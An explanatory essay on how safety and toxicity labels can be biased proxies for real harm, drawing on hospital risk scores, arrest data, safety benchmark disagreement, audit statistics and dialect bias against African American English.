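# When safety labels are biased proxies for harm

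## What is a biased proxy label?

A safety label is a short verdict, such as "toxic", "hateful" or "unsafe", that somebody attaches to a piece of content. Companies and researchers collect these labels in bulk, train content filters and language models on them, and grade the finished systems against more labels of the same sort. The labels are meant to record a target harm, which is a harm in the world, such as a post frightening or humiliating a reader or helping someone plan an attack. Usually nobody observes the target harm directly. The dataset instead contains a proxy label, the recorded verdict that stands in for that harm. Often the verdict comes from an annotator, a person who labels content for pay or on request.

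Social scientists have long faced this problem. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, list other things that nobody can measure directly, including socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, such as income, test scores or arrests. Errors arise when people forget that they made an inference and treat what they observed as the thing they wanted to measure. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, include the "toxicity" of online comments among these things, because annotators' ratings measure it only indirectly and can be wrong.

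Proxy labels can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or over-flagging, is harmless content labeled harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that are labeled harmful. A false negative, or missed harm, is harmful content labeled harmless, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that are labeled harmless. Calculating either rate requires someone to know which items are actually harmful, but people use proxy labels to avoid having to determine that.

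### Error that averages out and error that does not

Jacobs and Wallach use height as their simplest example. When someone measures a person many times with a ruler, each reading equals the true height plus a small error, because the ruler tilts or its marks are coarse. If these errors are random and scatter evenly around zero, the average of the readings approaches the true height. On dating profiles, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by a larger amount. Collecting more profiles would not correct the average.

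The height errors in the dating profiles tend to go in one direction, so they do not average out with more data. In a proxy label, this is called label bias. The errors are also larger for one group than for another. A label has group-dependent error when its error rate differs between groups of people, dialects or languages. Such error distorts comparisons between groups, whereas if everybody added exactly two centimetres, a comparison of men's and women's heights would still be correct.

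Suppose annotators give yes-or-no harm labels to 1,000 harmless posts from each of two communities, and wrongly flag 50 from one and 150 from the other. The false positive rates are 5% and 15%. Labeling another 100,000 posts the same way would make the estimates of those rates more precise but would not close the gap, and a filter that fits the labels well will reproduce it.

This is awkward, since "get more data" is the standard remedy in machine learning. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two colleagues. One builds a smile detector, notices that it misses more smiles on women, collects more pictures of women, and fixes the problem. The other builds a tool to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates. His model marks down women, so he also collects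 more examples of women, and nothing changes. The smile detector had too few women in its data. The hiring tool had ratings that stood in for ability, and every new example arrived with the same slant. Had the ratings been noisy in a purely random way, Suresh and Guttag note, enough data would have brought the model to roughly where correct ratings would have put it. (For yes-or-no labels this needs some care, because random flips shift the overall rate of flags, but evenly spread flips leave the ranking of items intact unless the labels are worse than guessing.)

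### Cost in place of illness

The standard case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, scores and eventual outcomes, which outsiders rarely see. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

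The score was supposed to reflect need for care, but the algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict how much money the patient would cost in the next one. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is appealing because it sums up a person's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets, and requires no cleaning. It also seems reasonable at first, because sick people do cost more.

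The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it looked fair when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close all the way up the scale. But the algorithm looked very unfair when judged on illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors record diagnoses.

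Both findings hold because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two broad causes in earlier research. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients find it harder to get to care because of distance, transport, jobs or child care. Race also matters directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients and through Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the mix of causes, an accurate forecast of spending had to be a biased forecast of sickness, so a better model of cost would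 not have removed the bias.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients whom the hospital put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance, so the 46.5% figure shows the size of the distortion and does not predict what a repaired tool would achieve.

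For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The three models differed little on ordinary performance measures. The largest difference was in cost, with the highest-risk group accounting for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. A developer choosing a label by predictive performance would therefore have thought the choice mattered little, even though switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group.

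The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested replacing only the cost label, using an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With this change, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a big improvement from an easy change, but the new label is still a proxy. It still includes cost, and its count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), a reanalysis of data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, argues that when every available measure contains error, fairness on one of them does not guarantee fairness on what they are meant to measure. It proposes treating health as unobserved and estimating it from several flawed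 measures at once. Some of those measures did err differently by race, but accounting for that did not improve fairness further once the model used several of them.

### Arrest in place of crime

Hospitals could go back and look at blood tests, but criminal courts have no equivalent. Many courts use risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS, a widely discussed one, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition leaves out every crime that does not lead to an arrest and counts every false arrest.

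According to the usual argument, arrests are a biased proxy for crime because police patrol some neighbourhoods, often minority ones, more heavily than others. People who break the law equally often then face different risks of arrest depending on where they live, and a model trained on arrests will rate those in heavily patrolled areas as more dangerous. If police then follow the model, they return to the same streets and record still more crime there.

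Lum and Isaac, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), tested this on drug crime in Oakland, California. They fed police records from 2010 into a predictive policing algorithm, which produced a map of expected drug crime for each day of 2011. As Science News described in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they compared the police data with an estimate of all drug use in the city, built from a national health survey and local demographics. Recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, while estimated drug use was spread across the city. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the algorithm would have sent officers back to places they were already over-policing. A real weakness of the comparison is its assumption that drug users commit their drug crimes near home. HRDAG's follow-up, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*,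 clarified that the data were police crime reports and not strictly arrests.

Police have far less discretion to ignore a robbery than cannabis possession, and some criminologists had concluded that arrests for violent crime were close to a racially unbiased measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this using violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. It included only incidents with a single victim and a single offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

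| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |

In this table, police arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders for every offence, and nearly twice the share for robbery. Arrest data would therefore understate the share of these robberies and assaults that Black offenders committed. We would not expect this result from the patrol argument alone.

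Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of all the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's rate.

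It is less clear why police make fewer arrests in such places. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents with a long experience of over-policing may be less willing to help them. The victim's race seems to matter. In the regression analysis, the association between a White offender and a higher chance of arrest was weaker when the victim was Black, and for rape and simple assault it reversed. The researchers warn against treating any single estimate from that analysis as "the effect of race", because their checks showed that the estimate changed with the sample of crimes.

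Their data also contain only crimes that reached the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents. A separate source is the US government's large household survey, which asks victims about the people who attacked them. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), Black people account for 33% of arrests for nonfatal violent crime and 13% of the population. That gap does not by itself show that arrest is a biased proxy, since the racial mix of offenders in the survey roughly matches the mix among arrestees. But a match on average does not show that arrest is a sound proxy either, because errors in different places can cancel out.

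Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, go further, writing that there are no reliable numbers on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That seems too strong for violence, given the victim survey, but it is closer to the truth for drug possession, which has no victim to interview. The direction of the error depends on the offence and the place, so a plausible explanation of how a proxy goes wrong is not enough to establish whether it overstates or understates crime. Police data probably exaggerated the concentration of drug crime in parts of Oakland, while arrests in Memphis understated assault.

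### Choosing the wrong quantity and measuring the right one badly

The cost label recorded cost accurately. Insurers know exactly what they paid, and Obermeyer and colleagues call costs "well measured". The developers' mistake was to use spending as the label when they wanted a measure of sickness. The dating profiles have the opposite problem, because height is the right quantity but people report it inaccurately.

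Arrest has both problems. It is a different thing from crime, and, as Suresh and Guttag note, some places record arrests more accurately than others. In the FBI data, some agencies may have left out incidents that led to no arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates.

The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, can help find either fault. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what problems remain. These are often problems with the label, because the model makes no errors. Asking what would remain if the recording were flawless too helps tell the two faults apart. Honest dating profiles would remove the problem, so better measurement can fix a label that is badly measured. The whole racial gap in illness would remain even with flawless records of cost, because cost is the wrong quantity,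 and a label for the wrong quantity needs to be replaced.

A biased proxy cannot always be replaced. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that are measurable but go unmeasured for practical reasons, such as detailed health needs. The hospital algorithm could be fixed because health is measurable, at least roughly.

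An annotator can give any post a safety label, regardless of what a moderator later does with it, whereas a court sees whether a defendant is rearrested only if it releases that defendant. Guerdan and colleagues therefore say that only one of the five sources of bias they describe, measurement error, applies to annotators' labels. They use the term broadly, for any systematic gap between the target and its proxy, so it covers both faults.

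A label can be a biased proxy because it measures the wrong quantity. Suppose a company wants to find posts that hurt people and asks annotators to mark every post that contains a slur. A gay man greets a friend with a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the group it targets use among themselves to express solidarity or pride. The annotator correctly marks the post as containing a slur, even though the post is harmless. More careful annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would mark the post too.

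Bad measurement can bias a label even when the company asks the right question, such as whether a post threatens somebody. An annotator who reads the post's language poorly may mistake a real threat for a joke and label it harmless. An annotator can also make the opposite mistake and see hostility in a friendly post in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English common among, but not unique to, African Americans.

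## Why does ordinary testing not reveal a biased label, and what does?

Developers usually test a content filter on held-out data, which are labeled examples kept out of its training. The filter passes if its verdicts match those labels. But the same annotators normally produced both sets of labels under the same instructions, so the test labels share any bias in the training labels. A filter can therefore pass while being badly wrong about harm, as an example with invented numbers shows.

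### Two groups with the same amount of harm

Three numbers determine how many of a group's posts annotators label harmful: the true share of harmful posts, the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR). The true positive rate is the share of harmful posts that annotators correctly label harmful, or one minus the false negative rate. For a group g:

share labeled harmful in g = FPR_g + (TPR_g − FPR_g) × true share harmful in g

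The formula is the sum of the correct flags (TPR times the harmful share) and the wrong ones (FPR times the harmless share). It assumes that, within a group, annotators are equally likely to misjudge any harmless post, and equally likely to misjudge any harmful one. If that is false, the two rates are averages over a particular mix of posts and hold only for that mix.

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 10% of each group's posts are harmful. Annotators catch 80% of the harmful posts from each group but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless posts from A and 20% of those from B.

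| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 180 |
| All posts flagged | 125 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 31% |

Someone who sees only the labels would conclude that group B posts harmful content about twice as often as group A, even though the true rates are identical.

Suppose a developer trains a filter on these labels, and the wrong flags follow something visible in the text, such as a spelling common in group B. The filter then learns to copy the labels exactly. Its accuracy on held-out labels is 100% in both groups, but its accuracy on actual harm is 93.5% in A and 80% in B.

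Fairness tests don't help if the auditor runs them on the same labels. A common test compares error rates between groups. The filter makes no errors when measured against the labels, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups and the test shows no difference. The real false positive rates are 5% in one group and 20% in the other.

A filter that detects harm perfectly would flag exactly the 100 harmful posts in each group. Measured against the labels, it would appear to miss 36% of the harmful posts in group A (45 of 125) and 69% in group B (180 of 260). An auditor would conclude that it is too lenient on group B, and a developer choosing by test score would reject it and keep the filter that copies the labels.

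### Different explanations for the same labels

Group B's high flag rate does not reveal the bias, because 26% also fits a true rate of harmful posts of 28% with a false positive rate of 5%, since 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.26. In that case, annotators treat the two groups alike and group B does post more harmful content. The figure would also fit a group in which half of all posts are harmful, if annotators caught only half of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest.

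Statisticians call the true rate non-identifiable here because different values of it would produce exactly the same data. There are three unknown numbers and only one observable number. A million more labels would pin down the 26% very precisely but would not help us choose between the three explanations. The choice matters because the explanations call for conflicting remedies. If annotators wrongly flag 20% of group B's harmless posts, they should flag fewer, but if 28% of the posts are harmful, flagging fewer would mean missing more of the harmful ones.

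More sophisticated statistics cannot solve this problem without outside information. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build models that treat the true outcome as a hidden quantity behind the proxy. In their diabetes example, a survey records who has been diagnosed, not who has the disease. They assume that people without health insurance need worse symptoms before they get diagnosed. They can't learn how much worse from the survey, so they draw on public health research about how common diabetes is. Where no such knowledge exists, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumption to see how much the conclusions change.

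COMPAS, a criminal risk tool that predicts rearrest, had passed a calibration test, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how many "hidden" reoffenders, people who committed a new crime without being arrested, would overturn that result. For simplicity, they assumed that all the hidden reoffenders were White and that there were no false arrests. Twenty were enough if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers capped the share of reoffenders who could be hidden at any one score, the number rose only to 30.

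Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk of reoffending. This apparent overestimate would disappear if 6.9% of the White offenders who committed new crimes had escaped arrest.

COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White ones. Under the same assumptions, hidden reoffending cannot shrink both gaps at once, so at least one of them is as large as it appears or larger. But this conclusion depends on those assumptions, and their plausibility varies by crime. Hidden White offenders are plausible for drug crime, while in the FBI data on robbery and assault, police arrested a smaller share of Black offenders, which would put more of the hidden reoffenders among Black defendants.

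### When more information makes predictions worse

When a label is biased, adding a feature to a model can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. A biased label can therefore undermine the common practice of giving a model all the available information, which people follow because they expect useful information to improve the predictions and the model to ignore the rest.

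Their main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes but a large effect on whether police catch them. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same arrest record, and will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is also more likely to be rearrested. Including the neighbourhood therefore makes a model better at predicting arrests while shifting its estimate of criminal behaviour in the wrong direction.

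The general result compares two models that both predict the proxy as well as possible. The small model uses a set of features X, and the large model uses X plus an extra feature Z. If the large model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with the true outcome among people with the same X, then the small model predicts the true outcome at least as well for them, measured by average squared error. This is because adding Z gives different predictions to people who previously got the same one, and that variation only adds error unless it varies with the true outcome.

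A simpler version applies to models that are linear in Z. Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. They can calculate the correlation with the proxy from their data, but estimating the correlation with the true outcome requires an assumption or some true labels.

A model with no information about a post would predict a 19.25% chance that it is labeled harmful, the average over groups A and B. A model given the writer's group would predict 12.5% for A and 26% for B, which fits the labels better. But the true rate of harm is 10% in both groups, so using the group makes predictions of actual harm worse. The average squared error, excluding the part neither model could avoid, rises from 0.0086 to 0.0131. Text filters rarely receive the writer's group as an input, but they do receive words and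 spellings that correlate with it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic copy of the patient records from the hospital study. They trained two models to predict cost. The large one used 150 features, and the small one used only the 128 that described current health, which excluded demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the small model enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

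Small models aren't better in general. Extra information helps as usual when the proxy equals the truth plus independent random noise. In the crime example, adding the neighbourhood also helps if it has a strong enough effect on behaviour. The researchers tested a range of such effects with arrest records from a large US county, but they had to simulate who reoffended. Their results therefore show how the answer depends on the assumed strength of the effect, but can't establish its true strength.

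### Construct validity

A held-out test does not check what social scientists call construct validity. This is how well a measurement captures the thing it is supposed to measure, known as the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it using several kinds of evidence. They describe seven aspects of it, which the table below applies to a toxicity label.

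| Aspect | Question about a toxicity label |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the labels look plausible to someone reading through them? |
| Content validity | Do the instructions cover everything that makes a post toxic, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the labels agree with other measures of toxicity that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the labels follow something else, such as dialect or swearing, more closely than they should? |
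| Predictive validity | Do the labels predict related things that annotators never saw, such as people leaving the conversation? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the labels support well-founded theories about toxicity? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when a platform acts on the labels? |

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts more of the same labels. It is easily confused with predictive validity, which requires a connection to something outside the labeling process. The hospital algorithm had high held-out accuracy but lacked predictive validity.

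Convergent validity can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes. This agreement would be falsely reassuring because all the tools share the same fault. Two sets of toxicity labels from similar annotators could also agree because they share a fault.

Disagreement is more informative, and it is common among safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They collected replies from 13 models to every benchmark's prompts, then graded each reply with all five grading methods. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own method marked 97% of the replies to its prompts unsafe, while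 the other four methods marked between 12% and 45% of the same replies unsafe.

They also ranked the models separately for each category of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For the category of hate, harassment and violence, the correlation was only 0.39. Within a single benchmark, the ranking for that category had a correlation of 0.72 with the rankings for other categories. So a model's position on "hate" depended more on the benchmark than on anything specific to hate. A "hate" score that changes this much between benchmarks is a weak basis for claims about hate, though this evidence is exploratory, with 13 models and categories matched by name.

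*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale, with 53 models and 48 benchmarks in its main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another, and this shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues note that a concept like safety may have several separate dimensions, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is bad. But the effect of format is a reason to be wary when two automated graders agree, because their agreement may be about style.

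### Checks that can reveal the bias

All the useful checks rely on information from outside the original labels. The most direct source is a trusted subset, a small sample relabeled by a slower and more reliable method. For posts, this might mean asking several people who know the dialect to read each one in context. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting true labels for a subset even when it is too small to train a model on.

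In the example, careful readers could distinguish between two explanations for group B's labels by checking 100 of its flagged posts, which no number of ordinary labels could do. If annotators wrongly flag 20% of the group's harmless posts, the readers will find that about 31 of the 100 are actually harmful. If instead 28% of the group's posts are harmful and annotators wrongly flag only 5% of the rest, the readers will find about 86.

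The readers need to check unflagged posts too, since an audit of flagged posts alone cannot find missed harm. Finding missed harm takes more reading because few unflagged posts are harmful. Group B has 740 unflagged posts, of which 20 are harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain about three. The auditor can then scale up the results from the flagged and unflagged samples to estimate the two error rates.

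Skipping that step and comparing only how often flags are right can mislead. If 2% of a community's posts were harmful and its annotators had the same error rates as those for group A, only about a quarter of their flags would be right, compared with 64% in A, because so few of the posts would be harmful.

The quality of a trusted subset depends on the people who label it and the instructions they follow. If the careful readers misread the dialect in the same way as the annotators did, they will confirm the wrong labels.

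Later outcomes, such as the blood tests and chronic conditions in the hospital study, avoid that problem because nobody has to judge the content again. Content moderation has few equivalents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, notes that halving a toxicity score need not halve people's exposure to harm, because developers have not calibrated the scores against what happens in the field. Outcomes also come from a skewed set of posts, because once a moderator removes a post, nobody can see what it would have done. Later outcomes are therefore better at revealing missed harm than over-flagging.

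A researcher can also write matched texts, which express the same message in two dialects, and compare their labels. Since the two versions should be equally harmful, a consistent difference in their labels suggests that the dialect affects the label. This avoids the problem of non-identifiability because the researcher holds the amount of harm constant across the two versions.

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the words and changing what the message does. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". From an unknown adult, it may be part of grooming. From an older sibling planning a surprise present, it is harmless. Anyone who labels the message without knowing the sender has to give both the same verdict, and one of the two verdicts will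 be wrong. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, although HateCheck offers harmful and harmless look-alikes for hate speech. (All three of them have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this way of defining harm.)

Matched texts depend on someone's judgment that the two versions are equally harmful, and a clumsy imitation of a dialect may not resemble how anyone speaks, so Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check the cases. Matched texts can show whether annotators or a filter react to dialect, but estimating how often this leads to errors on real posts requires a sample of real posts.

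Whichever check they use, auditors should report both false positive and false negative rates for every group, because a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list on Hindi written in Latin letters. The list contained Hindi words only in Devanagari script, so it flagged none of the harmless posts and missed all of the implicit hate. An auditor who reported only false positives would have ranked these Hindi speakers as the best treated of eleven language groups.

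### Gaps that appear by chance

When an auditor compares error rates across groups, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups can be large even if the filter treats everyone the same.

If a filter has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups and an auditor tests it on 100 cases per group, the observed rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten rates is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate and the lowest about 1.5 below, so the gap between them is roughly 9 points. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the average gap was 9.2 points. The table gives some of their other results, in percentage points, all for groups with the same true error rate of 10%.

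| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Other ways of summarising differences between groups have the same defect. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that a range of common measures exaggerate the true differences on average, most of all when some groups are small. They could write down the size of the exaggeration exactly for the variance between groups:

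expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

In the example with ten groups, the true variance is zero, but the auditor should expect to observe a variance of 9 (the square of 3 points).

Analysts usually put an interval around a complicated statistic by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and recalculating the statistic each time. This works poorly for gaps between groups because the new samples keep the noise of the original data and add more, which inflates the gap a second time. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with no true gap, their 95% intervals never included zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals included it in only 64% to 76% of trials. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimate of the variance, which subtracts both layers of noise.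 On a standard dataset of adults' incomes, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

For the best-minus-worst gap, Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The auditor pools the results from all groups and randomly reassigns them, keeping each group the same size. Any gap in the shuffled data is due to chance. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large a gap to expect under equal treatment and how often chance produces one as large as the real gap.

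DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that the plain shuffling test checks whether two groups are identical in every respect. If the groups differ in some other way, such as how much harmful content they post, the test may report unfairness too often even though the filter performs equally well for both. One improvement is to shuffle harmless and harmful cases separately. Another, called Studentizing, is to divide the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled results.

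The auditor should also keep related cases together when shuffling. Test writers often produce many sentences from one template, such as the same insult with different group names, and a filter tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The auditor should then shuffle whole templates rather than single sentences. Sabadin and colleagues had only about 20 templates per language for implicit hate, so the gap they expected by chance was about 1.7 times what it would have been with independent cases.

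Even so, the test could separate real gaps from noise. One system tested was a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt, reply or post is unsafe. The rate at which it over-flagged differed by 11.2 percentage points between the best and worst of eleven languages, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The rate at which it missed implicit hate differed by 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance.

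None of these methods can repair a biased label. If an auditor runs a permutation test on groups A and B with the original labels, a filter that copies those labels will show a gap of zero at any sample size. The auditor therefore needs many test cases with trusted labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at a normal error rate of 10%, an auditor needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

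Those numbers apply separately to harmless and harmful cases, so an audit of ten groups needs around 4,000 trusted labels to find the larger difference and 16,000 to find the smaller one. If only 10% of posts are harmful, an auditor who samples at random has to read about 2,000 posts from each group to find 200 harmful ones. That is a good reason to use written test cases alongside real posts.

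## Are toxicity labels inflated for African American English?

AAE has its own grammar. "I be at the office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then, and "I been knowing that" means that the speaker has known it for a long time. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him", so the sentence is not an insult. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes these patterns and several others.

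People who don't speak AAE often hear it as obscene or offensive, which *Rejected Dialects* (2025) attributes mainly to prejudice against African Americans. Two studies from 2019 reported that this prejudice affects widely used toxicity datasets, and later papers usually cite this finding as settled. The studies provide strong evidence of bias in models trained on the labels, but weaker evidence of bias in the labels themselves.

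### Inferring dialect from words

Tweets are not labelled by dialect, so both studies relied on a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. They matched about 60 million tweets that included locations with census figures on the race and ethnicity of people living nearby. The model learned which words are associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. For a new tweet, it estimates the share of the words associated with each group. Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if the share for the Black group is above 80%.

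High-scoring tweets contain spellings and grammar that linguists associate with AAE, but the model's scores also depend on topic. *How AI Fails* (2025) uses the same scores to pick 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English ones. The model rates one of the paper's sample tweets, "Roll Tide Roll!!! #2013 BCS National Champions", 97.5% white, although it is a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team and is not in any particular dialect. Calling tweets "AAE-aligned" or "white-aligned" is therefore safer than saying that they are in AAE or that a Black person wrote them.

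Asking speakers of African American English (AAE) would be a better check. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators say whether they identify as AAE speakers and then mark each AAE tweet as natural, mixed or unnatural.

### Labels and dialect in two corpora

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled: the Davidson corpus (Thomas Davidson and others, 2017) and the Founta corpus (Antigoni-Maria Founta and others, 2018). The table shows how strongly each label correlates with a tweet's estimated AAE share.

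| Corpus | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

The milder labels, "offensive" and "abusive", correlate with AAE much more strongly than the severe ones do. In the Davidson corpus, the "hate speech" label is slightly less common among AAE-aligned tweets.

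Sap and colleagues checked whether any single word explained these results by removing the tweets that contained each word in turn. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the correlation for "hateful" in the Founta corpus, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", the form that many Black speakers use among themselves. But removing one swear word leaves all the others in place, so this check can't rule out that swearing as a whole explains the correlations.

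The way researchers collected the tweets is a bigger problem. Harmful posts make up at most about 3% of Twitter (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*), so dataset makers rarely sample at random. Davidson's team searched for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary, and annotators then labeled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. Hatebase also contains usually harmless words such as "yankees" and "bird".

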